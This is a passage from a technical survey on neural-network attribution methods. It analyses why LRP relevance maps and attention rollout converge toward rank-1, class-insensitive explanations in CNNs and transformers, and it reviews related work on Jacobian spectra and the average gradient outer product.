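
Subtraction is enough if the classes differ in their positive contributions, the arithmetic preserves that difference, and we only need to know where in the image the evidence lies.

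### Different rules for different layers

Composite LRP uses LRP-z in the dense layers, which separate the classes, to preserve the class differences. It uses LRP-αβ, which is less noisy, in the convolutional layers below them.

Sixt and colleagues tested it with α1β0 and α2β1. When they randomised VGG-16's parameters, the maps changed, whereas the z+ maps hardly did. In the CSC curves, random vectors stayed apart through the three dense layers and began to align as soon as they entered the convolutional layers, which explains why the maps changed.

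LRP-z assigns 512 relevance values, one per channel, to each of the 49 locations in VGG-16's last feature map. Local convergence in the convolutions then reduces these to roughly one number per location. This fits what Sixt and colleagues observed in the randomisation test, where the underlying image structure seemed to be only rescaled locally.

In ResNet-50, the composite rule applies LRP-z only to the single dense layer. Below that layer, global average pooling gives every location the same gradient vector, and the convolutions on the 7×7 grid then mix locations as well as channels. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite rule did not prevent global convergence in this network.

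### Relevance in residual networks

The obvious response is to design a rule specifically for residual networks. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, propose one that divides relevance wherever a skip connection rejoins its residual branch. If the two contribute $h_s$ and $h_m$ to a unit with relevance $R$, they receive

$$R_s=\frac{|h_s|}{|h_s|+|h_m|}\,R,\qquad R_m=\frac{|h_m|}{|h_s|+|h_m|}\,R .$$

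This keeps the total relevance constant but discards another sign. If the skip connection contributes 5 and the branch −4, LRP-z gives them shares of 5 and −4. The new rule gives them 5/9 and 4/9, so the branch receives positive relevance even though it lowers the unit's activation. Since the method also uses the z+ rule in the convolutions, pooling layers and dense layer, all the matrices in its chain are non-negative with columns that sum to 1.

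Skip connections slow convergence. If an identity skip carries half of the relevance, it preserves half of the difference between two relevance vectors. Sixteen such blocks, the number in ResNet-50, would leave 1/65,536 of the difference if the branches transmitted none of it. If the skips carried 90% of the relevance instead, 19% of the difference would remain. How much remains therefore depends heavily on the activations, and a CSC test would show which case applies. Otsuki and colleagues tested neither CSC nor class sensitivity.

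The maps were evaluated by inserting and deleting pixels in order of relevance. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the proposed method scored 54.5, compared with 37.1 for Grad-CAM and 1.1 for the LRP baseline. But these scores have the same weakness as the blurring tests, because they concern only the correct class.

Much of the gain may also come from rounding each map to eight levels. In a version that sent no relevance through the identity skips, the score was 51.0 with rounding and 37.6 without. The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, so rounding can change the score only by creating ties, which the sorting procedure must then break some other way, such as by position. The paper gives no scores for rounded versions of the other methods' maps.

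A variant in the appendix is more promising for class sensitivity. It scored 64.4 using a stabilised form of LRP-z after the eighth residual block and the z+ rule in the other layers. This puts a signed rule in the layers with 7×7 grids, where composite LRP failed. Convergence there should be weaker than under z+ alone, although the splitting rule still discards the sign of each branch and the lower blocks can still converge locally.

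### The cost of negative relevance

Sixt and colleagues suggest propagating negative relevance, as DeepLIFT does. The results for α2β1 show that negative values alone are not enough. The stronger negative terms of α5β4 weaken the convergence on VGG-16 but make the maps noisier.

Raising α and β together in LRP-αβ increases the differences between the maps for different classes, but it also increases differences between neighbouring pixels that have nothing to do with the class. Both effects occur because raising α and β increases the variation among the entries of an LRP-αβ matrix and leaves their average unchanged. The average produces the part of the map that all classes share, while the variation produces both kinds of difference.

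Positive and negative relevance can both become very large while their sum stays constant. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the total absolute relevance can grow by at most a factor of $\alpha+\beta$ per layer, where β is the size of the negative weight. The factor is 3 for α2β1 and 9 for α5β4, so the limits after sixteen layers are about 43 million and $1.9\times10^{15}$ times the original score. Real maps may stay far below these limits, but the rule itself does not keep the opposing terms small.

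LRP-z has no such limit because it divides by sums that can be close to zero. In a ReLU network these denominators cancel along the chain, but the map can still jump when a unit switches on or off. In the toy network, the score of A near the input $(1,1)$ is

$$2(x_1+x_2)+|x_1-x_2| .$$

As $x_1$ rises past 1, the LRP-z map jumps from $(1,3)$ to $(3,1)$, while the score passes continuously through 4. The z+ map is close to $(2,2)$ on both sides of 1. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this is typical of the two rules when a single ReLU switches, although either can jump when a max-pooling layer selects a different unit.

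In a test on VGG-16, adding noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ to the input changed the LRP-z map by 1.5%, but the maps of the other rules by only 0.06% to 0.11%. LRP-z also assigned 92% of the class score to the network's bias terms, compared with 16% for z+, because its positive and negative pixel values largely cancelled.

The jump in the toy network is correct because the slope of the score changes at that point, and the LRP-z map reflects that change. A smoother map might be easier to read, but it would have to show something other than the slope at that exact input.

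### Averaging relevance maps

One can also average relevance maps over slightly altered copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies how quickly such an average approaches its expected value as the number of copies grows. "Convergence" in the title refers to this, not to the backward chain approaching rank 1.

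They compared two averages over separate sets of altered copies of the same image, using ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny on 1,000 ImageNet images. With every average scaled to length 1, the two averages for squared gradients typically differed 2.1 to 5.1 times as much as those for α1β0. α2β1 lost most of this advantage, and on ResNet-50 with 25 copies it was about as unstable as the squared gradient. Dividing the published ratios shows that α2β1 averages varied roughly 2.2 to 2.7 times as much as α1β0 averages, which directly measures how much instability negative relevance adds.

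However, averaging cannot restore class sensitivity to a fully converged z+ rule. Each altered image has its own chain $c_i\mathbf 1^T$, but all the chains share the factor $\mathbf 1^T$, so their average still has rank 1.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is also too weak to be of much use for individual pixels. Under α1β0, if the starting weights sum to 1, each pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever the network's weights. With 50 copies, the resulting bound puts the average for any one input value within 0.19 of its expected value with 95% probability. But VGG-16 has 150,528 input values, so the average entry in a map that sums to 1 is about 0.000007, far smaller than 0.19. For α2β1, the range in the bound at sixteen layers is about 3.2 billion, far above the limit of 43 million from Gibaru and Nyiri.

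Binder and colleagues argue that because the bound doesn't depend on the size of the weights, it explains why LRP maps change little when one randomises the upper layers. But the bound doesn't imply that the maps will change little, since relevance can move from a cat to a dog without any value leaving its permitted range. Their bounds on singular values don't help either, because they limit the largest singular value of each layer's matrix, whereas convergence depends on the ratio of the second to the first. The experiments compare averages for the same image without changing the explained class, so they test neither CSC nor class sensitivity.

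### Sinkhorn propagation

Gibaru and Nyiri's own proposal, Sinkhorn propagation, treats relevance as a flow along the network's connections, with equal amounts entering and leaving every hidden unit. Whereas the z+ rule divides this flow one unit at a time, starting from the output, Sinkhorn propagation computes the entire flow at once, keeping it as close as possible in relative entropy to the positive contributions of the forward pass.

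If $\rho_{uv}$ is the forward contribution of unit $u$ to unit $v$, the solution has the form

$$\pi_{uv}=\rho_{uv}\,\frac{\varphi_v}{\varphi_u},$$

with one positive number $\varphi$ for each unit. The algorithm adjusts these numbers one after another, repeatedly, until the flow balances.

Suppose an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden units, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output score of 5. The z+ rule splits the score using only the last layer, so it sends 4 through the first unit and 1 through the second. Sinkhorn propagation uses both layers and sends 10/3 and 5/3.

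A second version includes negative contributions. Its total absolute flow is provably at most $e\approx2.72$ times the total of the contributions it starts from, so it avoids the unlimited growth with depth that LRP-αβ allows.

Gibaru and Nyiri tested class sensitivity but not CSC, and found both versions about as class-insensitive as z+. The theorem on non-negative products doesn't fully explain this, because the numbers $\varphi$ depend on the chosen output, so each class has its own matrices. A likely reason is that the flow has to stay close to the forward contributions, which are the same for every class except in the last layer.

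The method is also slow. The positive version took 22 seconds per image and the signed version took 93, compared with 0.16 for z+. On 200 photographs of pets, the positive version placed 64% of its relevance on the animal, compared with 58% for a random map. The signed version and z+ both placed about 82% there.

Sinkhorn maps can change even when the network's function does not. In the example above, multiplying the first hidden unit's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 does not change the output. The z+ rule still sends 4 through that unit, but Sinkhorn propagation now sends 30/7 instead of 10/3.

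## Does the same thing happen in transformers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional image classifiers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, image patches or the columns of a table, and keeps one vector for each. An attention layer computes a matrix of weights $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. A softmax makes the weights in each row positive and scales them to sum to 1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix to get its value vector, then adds to token $i$ the average of all the value vectors, weighted by row $i$ of $A$. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then processes each token separately.

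Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, summarises how attention mixes tokens over many layers. It averages the heads in each layer, averages the result with the identity matrix to represent the skip connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\left(I+A^{(l)}\right).$$

Row $i$ of $R$ is a list of scores for how much output token $i$ draws from each input token.

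Rollout uses only the attention weights from the forward pass, so it is not a gradient method. But like the z+ rule, it multiplies non-negative matrices. The rows of these matrices sum to 1, whereas under the z+ rule the columns do, so the algebra is the same up to a transpose. The shrinking-cone argument therefore applies to the rows of the product.

Convergence has a different effect in rollout, however, because the starting vector selects an output token, not a class. A rank-1 rollout therefore gives the same scores for every output token. Rollout can't distinguish classes at any depth, because its formula doesn't depend on the class. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about attention-based methods in general.

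### The Dobrushin coefficient

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how far apart the rows of such a matrix are:

$$\kappa(P)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|P_{ij}-P_{kj}| .$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ is 0 if all rows of $P$ are equal, so that $P$ has rank 1, and 1 if two rows have no tokens in common. If every pair of rows overlaps by at least $\delta$, in the sense used for the z+ rule, then $\kappa$ is at most $1-\delta$. Unlike Birkhoff's coefficient, $\kappa$ can be below 1 even when the matrix contains zeros. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients, so multiplying the layers' coefficients gives an upper bound for the whole rollout.

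Suppose two tokens have the attention matrix on the left in every layer:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde A=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $A$ differ by 0.4 in each entry, so $\kappa(A)=0.4$. Averaging $A$ with the identity raises the coefficient to 0.7. After ten layers the bound is $0.7^{10}\approx0.028$, and the rows of the product are $(0.676,0.324)$ and $(0.648,0.352)$. Their entries differ by 0.028, which equals the bound, and both rows are close to $(2/3,1/3)$. Rollout therefore gives the first input token about two thirds of the credit for every output token.

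Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, used this coefficient to show how close a rollout is to rank 1. Let $v$ be the average of its rows. If we replace every row by $v$, the largest total change in any row is between $\kappa(R)$ and $2\kappa(R)$. They also bound each layer,

$$\kappa(\tilde A)\le\tfrac12\left(1+\kappa(A)\right),$$

and prove that $\kappa(\tilde A)$ is never much below 1/2 when there are many tokens. A single layer can therefore do little more than halve the distance between rows.

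### Contraction in trained models

Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. For each depth, they averaged the rollout over the test set and computed its coefficient. The last column of the table is for comparison.

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | $2^{-L}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
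| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At every depth they tested, the coefficient is between 1.4 and 1.8 times $2^{-L}$. If all the rows of each attention matrix were equal, the rollout would be $2^{-L}I$ plus a rank-1 matrix, and its coefficient would be exactly $2^{-L}$. So the attention in these models probably gives nearly the same mixture to every token, at least on average, and the rate of contraction mostly reflects the weight of 1/2 that rollout assigns to the skip connection. If that weight were 0.9, twenty layers with equal rows would have a coefficient of 0.12, about 130,000 times larger than with a weight of 1/2.

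The predictions were about as accurate with 20 layers as with 3, although the coefficient fell by a factor of more than 100,000. The accuracy doesn't show whether the token vectors became alike, because the models average all their token vectors before making a prediction and may not need distinct ones at the end.

The paper acknowledges that its bound doesn't prove that the coefficient must fall with depth, because the attention matrices could have coefficients that approach 1 in later layers. The experiment compared the average row $v$ of trained and untrained models, but not the coefficients, so it doesn't show whether training speeds up contraction. In the trained models $v$ was further from uniform, with a total difference of 0.13 to 0.16 compared with 0.018 in the untrained models. The data come from one group of patients and three training runs. The paper also warns against reading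 rollout scores as faithful attributions. Over all 72 variables, the rollout ranking had almost no correlation with a ranking from averaged gradients, although the two shared half or more of their top six variables on average.

### When the bound is exact

The layerwise bound can fail badly. Suppose each of two tokens attends only to the other:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde A=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

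Here $\kappa(A)=1$, so the bound allows $\kappa(\tilde A)$ to be as large as 1, but the actual value is 0. This example is from Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, which proves exactly when the bound holds with equality. Some pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ whose rows are the furthest apart must satisfy

$$A_{ii}\ge A_{ji}\quad\text{and}\quad A_{jj}\ge A_{ij}.$$

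Each of the two tokens attends to itself at least as much as the other attends to it, so averaging with the identity adds to the difference between their rows instead of cancelling part of it.

Random attention matrices met this condition only 24% to 30% of the time. Rola then tested DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, on 512 images. Among the image patches, the condition held in 24,566 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer. It also almost always held for the words in two language models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. It held in 91% and 64% of cases in two image classifiers trained with labels, but in only 11% to 44% of cases in transformers for tabular data. Rola doesn't know what causes the difference.

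The bound for the product can be loose even when the bound for every layer is exact. For example, suppose that in one layer of a four-token model, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to each other, and so do tokens 3 and 4. In the next layer, the pairs are 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Both layers satisfy Rola's condition and both rollout factors have a coefficient of 1, so the bound for the product is 1. But after both layers, each token has received a quarter of its weight from every token, so the true coefficient is 0.

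Something similar happens in DINOv2. The bounds for its small, base and large versions average 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065 per image, while the coefficients of the averaged rollouts are 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. Part of this gap comes from averaging over images, which can only lower the coefficient.

Rola didn't test models such as GPT-2, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore attends only to itself, so its row in the rollout is always $(1,0,0,\dots)$. If the rows converge, they must converge to this one. Suppose the second token splits its attention equally between itself and the first. Its own share of the rollout is $0.75$ after one layer and $0.03$ after twelve, and the first token gets the rest. In a deep model like this, a converged rollout would give all the credit to the first token of the text, whatever that token was.

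### A collapsed rollout in a working model

The 0.0022 figure is for DINOv2-L, which has 24 layers, and describes the rollout averaged over 512 images. For single images, the average coefficient must be at least 0.0022 and at most 0.065, the average of the bounds. Even at 0.065, the scores for any two output patches of a typical image would be almost the same.

If tokens really mixed this way, the vectors for all the patches of an image would be nearly identical at the end of the network. Yet people use DINOv2's patch vectors to label the object at each pixel and to estimate depth from a single image, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. Rola concludes that a model can work well even when its rollout has nearly collapsed.

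Rollout leaves out several parts of the network that could keep the patches distinct. One is the pair of matrices that transform the values before and after the averaging. These have both positive and negative entries, and the negative ones can again change the result a lot. Suppose two tokens hold the numbers 3 and 1, and both attend equally to each token, so the average is 2. Rollout gives 2.5 and 1.5, which halves the difference. If the value weight is −1, the attention layer instead adds −2 to each token, which gives 1 and −1. The difference is still 2, and the part that the tokens had in common is gone.

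Rollout also omits the MLPs and the normalisation layers. The MLPs act on each token separately and can amplify small differences between tokens, while the normalisation layers rescale each token's vector. DINOv2 also multiplies each channel of the output of every attention layer and MLP by a learned factor, so the skip connection doesn't have the fixed weight of 1/2 that rollout assumes. Rola doesn't determine which of these parts matters most.

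### Attention products and token vectors

An attention product can approach rank 1 without the token vectors doing so. In *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026) measured both in the same small transformers, which they trained on news articles, handwritten digits, and photographs of cats and dogs. To measure the attention products, they picked $t$ layers at random, took one head's attention matrix from each, and multiplied the matrices in order. They then subtracted the product's best rank-1 approximation and divided the norm of the remainder by the norm of the product. This ratio is $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$, which also defines convergence of the backward chain.

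The ratio fell as they multiplied more matrices, with 100 random selections for each $t$. These products contain no identity matrices, so the decay doesn't depend on rollout's weight of 1/2. The decay was slower in models that used Sinkhorn normalisation, which makes the columns of each attention matrix sum to 1 as well as the rows. Averaged over products of up to eight layers, these models kept a higher ratio than ordinary ones in 98.6% of selections on the news articles, but in only 65.5% on the digits. The advantage disappeared for independent random matrices, so normalisation alone can't explain the advantage. The way attention in one layer depends on attention in the layers before it must also matter.

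To see how alike the token vectors became, they subtracted the average vector from each one and measured the size of the remainder. The tokens stayed distinct with skip connections but became alike from the first layers without them. On the digit and cat-and-dog images, Sinkhorn normalisation slowed the decay of the attention products but made almost no difference to the token vectors, so measuring one is a poor substitute for measuring the other.

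Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that the token vectors collapse in a network that has only attention layers, without skip connections or MLPs. As Lapenna and colleagues summarise the result, the output approaches a rank-1 matrix doubly exponentially with depth. This is much faster than in a product of fixed matrices, because the attention weights depend on the tokens. As the tokens become more alike, attention becomes more uniform and mixes them even faster. For Sinkhorn attention, Lapenna and colleagues derive a similar bound. If the attention scores are small, differences of size $r$ before a layer are at most a constant times $r^3$ after it. With a constant of 1, the bound for initial differences of 0.5 is 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. Halving the differences at each layer would leave 0.0625 after three layers.

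The output of a network with attention and skip connections is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either passes through one head or bypasses the layer. The path that bypasses every layer has the identity as its token matrix, which has no tendency towards rank 1. Lapenna and colleagues trained all their models with skip connections and removed these connections only for the measurements. A network trained without them might behave differently.

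### What this means for relevance

Even when the attention product along a path has rank 1, the relevance can still depend on the class. If the product is $P$ and the value matrices along the path multiply to $W$, the contribution of input token $j$ to the score at output token $i$ is

$$P_{ij}\,(x_j^TWu_k),$$

where $x_j$ is the input token's vector and $u_k$ holds the output weights for class $k$. Suppose all the entries of $P$ are 1/2, the two input tokens are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $Wu_k$ is $(1,0)$ for class A and $(0,1)$ for class B. The maps are then $(1/2,0)$ and $(0,1/2)$, which are orthogonal. The attention product no longer distinguishes output tokens, but the chain of value matrices still separates the classes.

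A method can lose this separation if it drops negative contributions in the linear layers. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui et al., 2024) drops them by using the z+ rule, following Chefer et al. (2021). We would therefore expect the relevance to lose its class information in a deep enough network, for the same reason as in VGG-16.

To get the final scores, however, the method then multiplies the relevance of every attention weight in each layer by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, averages over the heads and adds the identity. It multiplies the resulting matrices together across layers, as in rollout. The factors are non-negative, so the rows of the product may converge. But each class has its own matrices because the gradient changes with the class, so a rank-1 product wouldn't make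 the maps for different classes equal.

The rows of these matrices don't sum to 1, and the speed of convergence depends on the size of the added terms. Adding 1 to every entry of a 2×2 identity matrix makes each layer multiply $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ by 3, while adding 0.01 brings the ratio to only 1.27 after twelve layers.

### AttnLRP and signed rules

Other versions of LRP for transformers keep the negative contributions. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance back only through the value vectors. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. When two quantities $a$ and $b$ are multiplied, each receives half of the product's relevance. At the softmax, AttnLRP uses gradient times input. If the softmax turns scores $z_i$ into weights $a_i$, the score $z_i$ receives

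$$z_i\Big(R_{a_i}-a_i\sum_k R_{a_k}\Big),$$

where $R_{a_i}$ is the relevance of the weight $a_i$. The subtraction produces values of both signs.

Arras and colleagues show that both methods can be implemented as gradient times input with a modified backward pass. The theorem on non-negative products therefore doesn't apply to them, and we have reason to expect them to behave more like LRP-z than like the z+ rule. The modifications change the matrices in the chain, so this argument isn't a proof.

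*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two methods agree with leave-one-out scores. A word's leave-one-out score is how much the model's output falls when the word is hidden. The tests used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, on short film-review sentences (SST) and full-length reviews (IMDB). The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out scores and the result of a removal test. The removal test compares the model's output after removing the least relevant words first with its output after removing the most relevant first. Higher is better for both measures.

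| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal test, SST | Removal test, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP on the short sentences, but hardly better on the long reviews. When You and colleagues held the attention weights constant in only some layers, agreement improved most in the middle and later ones. They attribute the gap mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on the local slope and can miss the effect of removing a word entirely. They may be right, but CP-LRP omits both the softmax rule and the half share for the attention weights, so the comparison doesn't show which omission causes the gap.

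They also prove that AttnLRP can give different explanations for the same function. Take $x_1x_2x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4. AttnLRP divides the result, 24, into 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, but into 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$. Leave-one-out gives 24 to each input either way.

But leave-one-out can give low scores to words the model relies on. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", hiding either word may barely change the output, so both get low scores. This may be why AttnLRP and CP-LRP both beat leave-one-out in the removal test. A low correlation with leave-one-out also isn't evidence of convergence, since a method can disagree with leave-one-out and still give very different maps for different outputs. Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlation in the table, but it averages true gradients.

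### CSC in language models

It is unclear whether anyone has measured CSC on a large language model. Sixt and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. A Dobrushin coefficient can't substitute for CSC because it describes attention without the value matrices, and a correlation with leave-one-out can't because it concerns a single output at a time.

The test would be easy to adapt to AttnLRP, with tokens in place of image locations. Comparing the channels at each token would show only local convergence. Comparing the total relevance of each token as well would show whether attention also spreads the relevance over the same tokens for every output. Jacobians of language models, by contrast, describe only the true derivative, so they can't show how a modified rule such as AttnLRP changes it.

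## Does concentration reflect the model or the method?

Identical maps for two classes are sometimes correct. In the toy network, the score for B changes exactly twice as fast as the score for A, so different maps for the two classes would be wrong.

We therefore need to know whether a method has lost the difference between two classes or the network hardly distinguishes them. Concentration comes from the model if it appears both in the true Jacobian and in how the scores respond when we change the input. It comes from the method if it appears only under a modified rule, as with the collapsed rollout of DINOv2-L.

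The Jacobian alone can't show whether concentration reflects the model or the method, because it describes only the effect of very small changes. A feature can account for the whole output even where the derivative is zero, as in the example behind Integrated Gradients.

Low rank also doesn't show whether concentration reflects the model or the method. A classifier with ten classes has a Jacobian with ten rows, so at most ten of its singular values are nonzero, however many pixels the image has. The relevant question is whether the Jacobian has fewer large singular values than the task needs. Products of random matrices describe networks at initialisation, so answering it requires measurements of trained networks.

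### Spectra before and after training

Haas and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden layers of 128 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and kept a fixed random half of the gates closed throughout. After training, the 30 largest singular values of the hidden layers' product split into two clusters, which they take as a sign of effectively low rank.

The untrained network plotted beside the trained one has 100 layers, so depth could account for part of the difference. A second experiment compares the same kind of network before and after training. This network has ten layers of 64 units and is trained to imitate a random linear map of rank 10. Training strongly changed only the top singular values. The map's output depends on only ten directions of the input, so this concentration reflects the task.

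Depth also makes training favour directions that are already strong. For fixed gates and suitably balanced initial weights, the authors prove that the $k$-th singular value changes at the rate

$$\dot s_k=L\,s_k^{\,2-2/L}\,g_k,$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $g_k$ measures how quickly the loss falls as $s_k$ grows. With one layer the exponent is 0, so the size of $s_k$ doesn't matter. With ten layers it is 1.8, and a singular value twice as large as another grows about 3.5 times as fast for the same $g_k$. In an ordinary ReLU network the gates depend on the input and change during training, so there the formula is only a plausible mechanism.

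### Residual blocks that share directions

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, studied residual networks trained on five image datasets. They computed the derivative of each residual branch without its skip connection, which is the matrix $G$ in a block's factor $I+G$. For each pair of blocks, they tested whether the leading singular directions of one block's $G$ also diagonalised the other's.

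In the trained networks, the blocks aligned along shared directions at nearly every depth. They were not aligned at initialisation, and training did not align them in networks without skip connections. The number of shared directions rose with the number of classes. In a fully connected network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the first ten singular values of each branch clearly exceeded the next ten. The largest singular value was close to $1/i$ in the $i$-th block, counted from where the alignment begins.

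An idealised version shows what this does to the whole chain. Suppose that sixteen blocks of width 512 share ten directions, that block $i$ stretches each of them by $1+1/i$, and that all other directions pass through unchanged. The factors multiply to

$$2\cdot\tfrac32\cdot\tfrac43\cdots\tfrac{17}{16}=17.$$

Ten singular values are then 17 and the other 502 are 1, so the participation ratio is about 14. The chain concentrates strongly but doesn't converge, because it scales the ten class directions equally.

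Even a rank-1 chain can be appropriate when there are only two classes. Li and Papyan prove that in a simplified model of binary classification, one of the best solutions has a rank-1 derivative in every block. A single direction is enough if only the difference between the two scores matters. The two classes' maps can then be exact opposites, which would look identical after taking absolute values.

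These networks had an unusually strong penalty on large weights, 0.01 or more, which the authors report strengthens the alignment. The penalty shrinks directions that the task doesn't need, so ordinary classifiers may show less concentration. The fully connected networks also classified only 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the convolutional ones reached 87% to 89%.

Li and Papyan left the study of transformers to later work. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) extends their measure to language models by comparing the derivatives of blocks across layers and tokens. The extended measure also leaves out the skip connections, so it doesn't directly give the spectrum of the full Jacobian.

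### The average gradient outer product

A Jacobian belongs to a single input. To find the directions that matter across a whole dataset, one can average over inputs:

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}J(x_j)^T J(x_j).$$

The matrix $G$ is the average gradient outer product. If a network with one output has the gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ at two inputs, $G$ is half the identity matrix, so neither direction dominates. If $G$ has rank $r$, the gradients at all the inputs in the average lie in the same $r$-dimensional subspace.

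*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2022) proposed that networks learn by giving more weight to features that influence the prediction more. This proposal later became the neural feature ansatz, the claim that after training, each layer's matrix $W_l^TW_l$ correlates highly with the average gradient outer product at that layer's input. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an exact version, in which $W_1^TW_1$ is proportional to the square root of $G$, the average gradient outer product at the network's input, has been proved for two-layer linear networks that start from balanced weights.

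The ansatz connects concentration to the task. *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) trained a network on a target that varies along only a few directions, and the first layer's weights developed the same low-rank structure. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), however, used the average gradient outer product to recover features for modular arithmetic that were useful but not low-rank.

The same matrix exists for any differentiable predictor. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) notes that, with surprisingly few samples, the matrix of a learned predictor resembles the matrix of the target function. Kernel machines, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples, can therefore have a concentrated $G$ too. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) uses this matrix to amplify important input features in a kernel method. Kernel machines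 have no layers to multiply together, so a long matrix product can't be the only source of concentration.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) gives a counterexample to the ansatz. Nearly all the data consist of the single input $(1,1,0,0)$, and the rest are random vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. The average gradient outer product is then close to a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

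which has rank 1, but it is nearly uncorrelated with the trained weights. The common input dominates the average, while the weights must also fit the rare ones. A concentrated $G$ can therefore come from the choice of data over which we average.

A low-rank $G$ is also weak evidence of class insensitivity, because $J^TJ$ sums the contributions of all the outputs. It shows that the network does not respond to many input directions, but the outputs for two classes can still depend differently on the remaining ones.

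### Linear maps of language models

Some of the lowest ranks come from language models, but the matrices behind them aren't true Jacobians. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, writes every nonlinear operation as a matrix $A(x)$ times $x$ and then freezes $A(x)$ at its value for the current input. This covers the attention weights, the gates of the activation functions and the scale factors of the normalisation layers. The result is one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and together they reproduce the model's output vector:

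$$y=\sum_i J_i^+x_i .$$

The relative error is below $10^{-13}$. Golden calls $J_i^+$ the detached Jacobian and measures its stable rank, $\sum_k\sigma_k^2/\sigma_1^2$. Across 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. At a stable rank of 1.01, the leading direction accounts for 99% of the sum of squared singular values, and $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ is at least 10.

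Reproducing the output at one input doesn't make $J_i^+$ a description of how the output changes. Take a network that multiplies $x$ by a matrix and then divides the result $h$ by its length:

$$h=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x,\qquad y=\frac{h}{\|h\|},\qquad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Freezing the length at 10 gives the first matrix below, while the true Jacobian is the second:

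$$J^+=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stable rank of $J^+$ happens to be 1.01, the same as the average for Qwen. But its dominant direction is the one direction that has no effect on $y$, because making $h$ longer doesn't change $h/\|h\|$. Golden warns that the detached Jacobian can be extremely different a short distance away.

He also used detached Jacobians to steer text. He computed one at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the tokens of a new phrase and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the matrix carries meaningful content, but it is weaker evidence that the model processes new inputs this way. A nearly rank-1 matrix sends every input to almost the same direction, so the experiment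 may amount to adding a fixed vector.

Even if every $J_i^+$ had rank 1, a token's total contribution could still depend on the output word we explain, because each token has its own matrix with its own dominant output direction. This resembles local convergence in a convolutional network. To decide whether the concentration comes from the model, we would have to compare these stable ranks with those of the ordinary Jacobian.

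### Effective rank in vision encoders

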